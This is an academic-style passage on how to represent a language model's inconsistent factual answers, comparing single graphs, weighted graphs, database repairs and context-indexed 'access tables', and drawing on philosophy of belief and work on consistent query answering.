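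A graph that records answers is accurate if it contains what the model returned. GPTKB is roughly this kind of graph. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it contains false and inconsistent statements, and consider "belief base" as fitting a name as "knowledge base". A good record also stores how each triple was elicited, so that readers can tell whether Lyon and Nice came from two wordings of the question or from a single reply. It also needs a way to mark denials and "I don't know", which plain triples cannot express.

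Presenting a graph as the model's beliefs is a stronger claim. If the graph lists both cities without recording how each was elicited, a reader would conclude that the model believes X was born in two places, although the model might reject that statement under every wording. If the graph lists only Lyon, it omits that the model affirms Nice when asked differently.

Researchers can test a graph meant to predict a model's answers by building it from one randomly chosen wording of each fact, then asking the model about each fact in another randomly chosen wording. On average, the share of answers the graph predicts correctly equals ParaRel's consistency score, which is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. BERT-large scored 61.1%.

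They could also ask in all $n$ wordings and keep the most common answer. If that answer appears $m$ times, the share $C$ of agreeing pairs satisfies

$$C \le \frac{m-1}{n-1} \le \frac{m}{n}$$

so the graph matches at least as large a share of the answers as the consistency score. In the *Seinfeld* example, consistency was 50%, but a graph that lists NBC matches 75% of the answers. The match could be worse for wordings that played no part in choosing the triple.

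A graph that predicts answers well has to include the model's errors, such as BERT-large's consistent answer that Microsoft created Yahoo! Messenger.

### Accepting whatever is probable enough

Building a consistent graph from inconsistent answers requires choosing which triples to keep. The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, shows that accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold can produce a contradiction, even if the probabilities are coherent.

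Suppose a lottery has ten tickets, exactly one of which wins, and we accept any statement with a probability above 0.85. "Ticket 1 loses" has a probability of 0.9, so we accept it, and we accept the same about each of the other nine tickets. We also accept that one of the ten wins, which is certain. These eleven statements cannot all be true.

The same can happen with birthplaces. If a model gives each of ten cities a 10% probability of being X's birthplace, the threshold rejects all ten. A graph with only positive triples then has no birthplace for X, but in a graph that also lists what is false, the ten denials contradict the statement that X was born in one of those cities.

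How much this matters depends on how many statements a rule connects. If a set of statements cannot all be true, at least one of them is false in every possible case, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. With a threshold $t$, each accepted statement has a probability of less than $1-t$ of being false. A contradiction among $n$ accepted statements therefore requires

$$n > \frac{1}{1-t}$$

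At a threshold of 0.85, a contradiction among accepted statements must involve at least seven of them. Two rival birthplaces can never both pass a threshold of one half, so a threshold that high prevents conflicting answers for single-answer relations. But rules can also link long chains of facts, and a threshold that guaranteed consistency among any 100 million statements would have to be 0.99999999, which few triples would pass.

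A language model's probabilities may not be coherent in the first place. *Are language models rational?* proposes a way to calculate how strongly a model believes a statement $p$, based on its possible replies to "Is it the case that $p$?":

$$\text{credence}(p) = \frac{\text{probability of assenting}}{\text{probability of assenting} + \text{probability of dissenting}}$$

Assenting includes "yes", "sure" and other forms of agreement. The formula leaves out evasive replies, which would otherwise make the belief look weaker than it is. Suppose a model assents with probability 0.6 and dissents with probability 0.2 when asked whether X was born in Lyon. Its credence is 0.75. Asked whether X was *not* born in Lyon, it might assent with probability 0.45 and dissent with probability 0.3, for a credence of 0.6. The definition doesn't require the two credences to add up to 1, and a threshold of one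 half would accept both statements. The paper notes that a model trained on sufficiently incoherent text could give both a statement and its negation more than 50%.

### Letting the wordings vote

Researchers could instead ask in several wordings and accept whatever most of them affirm. This too can turn consistent answers into an inconsistent graph. Let P be "X was born in Lyon", Q "X died in Lyon" and R "X was both born and died in Lyon", so that R is true exactly when P and Q are:

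| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Wording 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers in each of the first three rows are consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent because they affirm P and Q while denying R.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all voters alike and all statements alike can turn every possible combination of consistent votes into a complete and consistent set of answers. One solution is to treat the statements differently, for example by voting only on P and Q and then deriving R. In the table, this would make R true, although R is false under two of the three wordings.

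Majority voting across wordings gives consistent results when each rule connects only two statements and the model's answers under each wording are consistent. If two statements are each accepted under most wordings, at least one wording must have led the model to accept both, so they are compatible. Voting therefore cannot produce two birthplaces for one person. But composition connects three statements, so voting could result in accepting that X's mother is Y and that Y was born in Lyon, while rejecting that X's mother was born in Lyon.

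### Repairs and consistent answers

Database researchers faced this problem before language models existed, because companies often merge databases with conflicting records. *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) treats an answer as reliable, or "consistent", if it holds in every repair of the database. A repair is a consistent database that differs from the original as little as possible.

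Suppose a graph lists both Lyon and Nice as X's birthplace and places both cities in France. The graph has two repairs, each keeping one birthplace. "X was born in France" is a consistent answer because it holds in both repairs, while "X was born in Lyon" is not because it holds in only one. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki give a similar example in *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, where an employee has two recorded salaries, 5,000 and 8,000. Nobody can tell which is right, but the employee earns more than 4,000 in either case.

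A consistent answer can still be false, for example if X was really born in Turin.

A simpler approach is to delete every triple that conflicts with another. Arenas and colleagues point out that this produces the intersection of all repairs rather than a repair. It leaves X without a birthplace, so the graph no longer implies that X was born in France, although each of the model's two answers implied it.

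The number of repairs grows exponentially with the number of conflicts. *A Dichotomy on the Complexity of Consistent Query Answering for Atoms* (2012) groups records that share a key, the part of a record that should determine the rest. For a single-answer relation, the key is the subject, and a repair keeps exactly one triple from each group. With $k$ independent conflicts, each between two answers, there are $2^k$ repairs. Twenty conflicts give about a million repairs, and 300 give about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

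A program can often find the consistent answers without listing the repairs. For example, Lyon is a consistent answer for X's birthplace if the graph lists Lyon and no other city for it. But Wijsen (2019), in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, reports that questions joining several facts can be coNP-complete even when the only rules are keys, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

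### Choosing between repairs

The set of repairs also depends on what "as little as possible" means. Wijsen gives an abstract example that we can restate with capitals. Suppose a model returns three triples, and the rules allow one capital per country and one country per capital:

| Triple | Conflicts with |
|---|---|
| (Wales, capital, Cardiff) | (England, capital, Cardiff) |
| (England, capital, Cardiff) | Both of the others |
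| (England, capital, London) | (England, capital, Cardiff) |

One repair keeps the first and last triples, which are true. The other keeps only the middle triple, which is false. This second set counts as a repair under the usual definition because adding back either of the deleted triples would restore a conflict. If we require the fewest deletions, only the true pair remains. But if we prefer triples in which the model is more confident, and it is most confident that Cardiff is the capital of England, only the false triple remains. A MaxSAT solver can also keep a false answer over true ones when the false answer has a high enough weight.

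Some rules call for adding links instead of deleting them. If a graph links A to B as a spouse but not B to A, adding the missing link or deleting the existing one would restore symmetry. Deletion alone would remove about 84% of the spouse triples in GPTKB v1.5. Adding the links makes more sense for a list of facts about the world, but in a graph meant to predict the model's answers, the added links would often be wrong because the model usually failed to name A when asked directly about B's spouse.

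Consistent answers also do not reflect how often the model gave each reply. Lyon and Nice each appear in one repair, whether the model answered Lyon for half of the wordings or for nine out of ten. Counting the repairs in which a statement holds does not correct this. *Exact and Approximate Counting of Database Repairs* (2021) describes a database with four repairs, where a pair of employees work in the same department in two of them, or 50%. That figure is a share of the possible repairs and need not match how likely the statement is.

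*Rewriting Consistent Answers on Annotated Data* (2024) extends consistent answers to databases that store a weight with each fact. It takes the lowest value that a statement has in any repair. Suppose the weights are confidences in X's birthplace, 0.9 for Lyon and 0.1 for Nice, and both cities are certainly in France. "X was born in France" then has a value of 0.9 in one repair and 0.1 in the other, so its guaranteed value is 0.1. If the weights are instead the probabilities of two exclusive possibilities, the statement has a probability of 1, so 0.1 is a correct lower bound but greatly understates what the answers agree on.

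Repairs can also combine answers that the model never gave together. Suppose one wording produces Lyon as X's birthplace and French as X's nationality, while another produces Turin and Italian. If the only rules are that each person has one birthplace and one nationality, there are four repairs, including one in which X is an Italian born in Lyon. Such a person could exist, but neither wording produced that combination.

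### Several graphs for one model

People have inconsistent beliefs too, and some philosophers explain them by dividing a mind into parts. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but the three together are not. Lewis thought they belonged to separate fragments of his mind, which guided him in different situations. He never used all three at once, so he never noticed the conflict.

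Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to explain why people fail to draw conclusions from what they know. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes his view that a person's beliefs are divided among several belief states, so the person may hold two premises in different states and never combine them. This resembles the composition failures in which a model could recall two facts but not the answer that follows from them.

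Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain what someone does, we need to know both what information they have and when it is available to them. A person may use a word easily in conversation but fail to think of it when it is the answer to a puzzle. Elga and Rayo therefore represent a state of mind as an "access table", which lists the information available for each purpose. A later version of the account, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), assigns a set of degrees of belief to each condition under which someone makes a choice, and requires only limited coherence within each set.

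A table of this kind can describe a language model without treating some of its answers as noise. Slocum and colleagues found two conflicting beliefs about gravity in the model they trained on false documents, and a single consistent graph can contain only one of them. A table can include both by giving each kind of request its own row, with a consistent graph in each.

### Whether the fragments explain anything

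A table with enough rows can fit any behaviour. If researchers ask a model about 1,000 facts in eight wordings each and use a separate row for each wording of each fact, the table has 8,000 rows, one for every answer they collected. It fits perfectly because it only records those answers, so it cannot predict the answers to a ninth wording.

Philosophers have raised similar objections about people. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments make theories of belief neither more accurate nor more explanatory. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* describes a dilemma for people who explain implicit bias by fragmentation. If a belief is just a tendency to behave in certain ways, calling someone's beliefs fragmented only restates that their behaviour is inconsistent. If beliefs are representations stored in the mind, the explanation comes from which ones the person can access, and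 the fragments add nothing. Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic. He considers a chess player who overlooks a checkmate despite knowing everything needed to find it, and finds fragmentation models more promising than another approach, but still a crude simplification.

Researchers could test this idea on language models by predicting answers to new wordings. They could define a few kinds of question in advance, such as English, Hindi and reversed questions, give each kind a row in a table, and fill the rows using some of the wordings. They would then assign new wordings to rows before seeing the answers. The rows describe a real pattern if the three-row table predicts those answers better than a single graph does, but not if the improvement appears only when each wording has its own row.

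Existing results partly support each side. Smolin and Wilder could predict many of a capable model's responses from a single hidden number per case, which favours one graph with weights. Elhelo and colleagues found that much of the variation in recall came from particular combinations of fact and format. A row for each format could capture those combinations only by listing the facts one by one, so it might not predict recall of untested facts.

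### Whether a model has beliefs to represent

If a belief is defined as whatever a model affirms under a stated elicitation method, a table describes the model's beliefs. Stricter definitions give different results.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive money and may not want it. They therefore look for a representation inside the model that meets their four criteria, each to some degree:

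| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth |
| Coherence | It obeys logic and does not change when a sentence is reworded |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output |

Coherence and uniformity bear most directly on whether one graph is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence lets us treat a model as having roughly one view of the world. If its representation of X's birthplace changes with the wording, there is no single view for a graph to describe. They also allow that a model might track the truth using different representations for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

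To meet the criterion of use, a graph of beliefs would have to predict things like a model's advice as well as its answers to direct questions. In one example given for the criterion, a model has to recommend the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If researchers alter the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" and it then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, this is evidence that the model uses that representation as a belief.

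*Are language models rational?* starts from the premise that beliefs are supposed to be true. Someone who is not a chef can imagine being one without error, but a belief that they are one would be defective. A model that has only learned to predict text is supposed to match that text, whether or not it is true. On this view, the model's internal states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world, and the model has no obligation to be coherent. The paper calls such a model arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational. Training a model to be truthful can change what its internal states are for, and the model is then obliged to be coherent.

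This view makes inconsistent answers hard to interpret. A model trained first on contradictory text and then to be truthful may contradict itself either because it failed to be coherent or because it accurately learned the contradictions in that text. The paper suggests separating the two explanations by training models on text whose coherence researchers control.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. A system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth at least some of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with *Are language models rational?* partly about what makes a state a belief. They define a belief by the role the state plays in the model. *Are language models rational?* also requires that truth be part of what the state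 is supposed to achieve.

*Are language models rational?* also applies a general argument for coherence, which shows how describing a model can conflict with improving it. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that X was born in Lyon and 0.6 that X was not. The Brier score adds up the squared distances from the truth, so lower is better:

| | Credences 0.7 and 0.6 | Credences 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
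| X was born in Lyon | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| X was not born in Lyon | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whichever statement is true. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case. A graph with the coherent numbers is therefore better for someone who wants to learn about X, but it describes the model less accurately because those numbers differ from the model's own.

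Another view, which Hase and colleagues suggested when they discussed editing, is that a model simulates different speakers. If so, each simulated speaker could have consistent beliefs even though the model's answers as a whole are inconsistent, and it would be natural to draw one graph per speaker. This could be tested with a prompt that leads the model to imitate, for example, a conspiracy theorist, which should change its answers to many related questions in the same direction. It is less clear that two neutral wordings of a question about a birthplace would lead the model to simulate different speakers, so the view may explain only part of the inconsistency that ParaRel measures.

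In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether models understand how assertion relates to belief. They used Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. They asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether such sentences made sense when a speaker called Robin said them.

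Overall, the models accepted these sentences more often than outright contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. Acceptance also depended on the situation. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of these sentences rose by 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it, compared with 15 and 6 points for ordinary sentences.

The researchers then asked each model separately what Robin would say in various situations, and which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. The two sets of judgements often conflicted. For example, a model might judge that Robin would never say the paradoxical sentence in a certain situation, then name that same situation as a possible reason she had said it. The models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox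 as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

The study shows that a model can have learned a rule about belief and assertion but apply it inconsistently in related tasks. An access table would describe this well, with one row for judging what Robin would say and another for interpreting what she said. The study does not test whether the models have beliefs of their own, since every question is about Robin.

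### Comparing the formats

Suppose researchers ask a model for X's birthplace in five English wordings and five Italian ones. The model answers Lyon every time in English, but in Italian it answers Nice four times and Lyon once.

| Format | Entry for X | What it preserves | What it loses | Prediction for a new Italian wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graph | Lyon | The most common answer | All disagreement | Lyon |
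| Weighted graph | Lyon 60%, Nice 40% | How often each answer occurs | When each answer occurs | Lyon, with 60% confidence |
| Set of repairs | Lyon in one repair, Nice in the other | What follows from either answer | How often and when each occurs | A city in France |
| Table by context | English: Lyon; Italian: Nice | Which answer goes with which kind of question | Exceptions within each row | Nice |

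The single graph matches six of the ten answers, and the table matches nine. But the table needs twice as many entries, and the researchers could have chosen to divide it by language because that happened to fit these ten answers. They would need to ask more questions in both languages to find out whether the division holds.

A weighted graph is better when nobody knows which kind of question will come next, because its weights indicate how often its most probable answer will be wrong. But it stores each fact separately. If the model also calls X French when asked in English and Italian when asked in Italian, the weighted graph would give both nationalities a probability but, unlike a table, which keeps these answers together, would not show which one goes with Lyon.

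Repairs suit someone who wants to learn about X rather than about the model. They let someone conclude that X was born in France without choosing between the cities, and they work even when nobody knows why the answers differ. But they predict less than a table does, and the harder questions may take too long to answer in large graphs.

Researchers can produce all four formats from a record that stores every answer along with how it was elicited, but they cannot reconstruct that record from any of the formats. So they can postpone choosing a format as long as they collect answers under enough different conditions. GPTKB uses a single English wording, so it can supply answers for only one condition.
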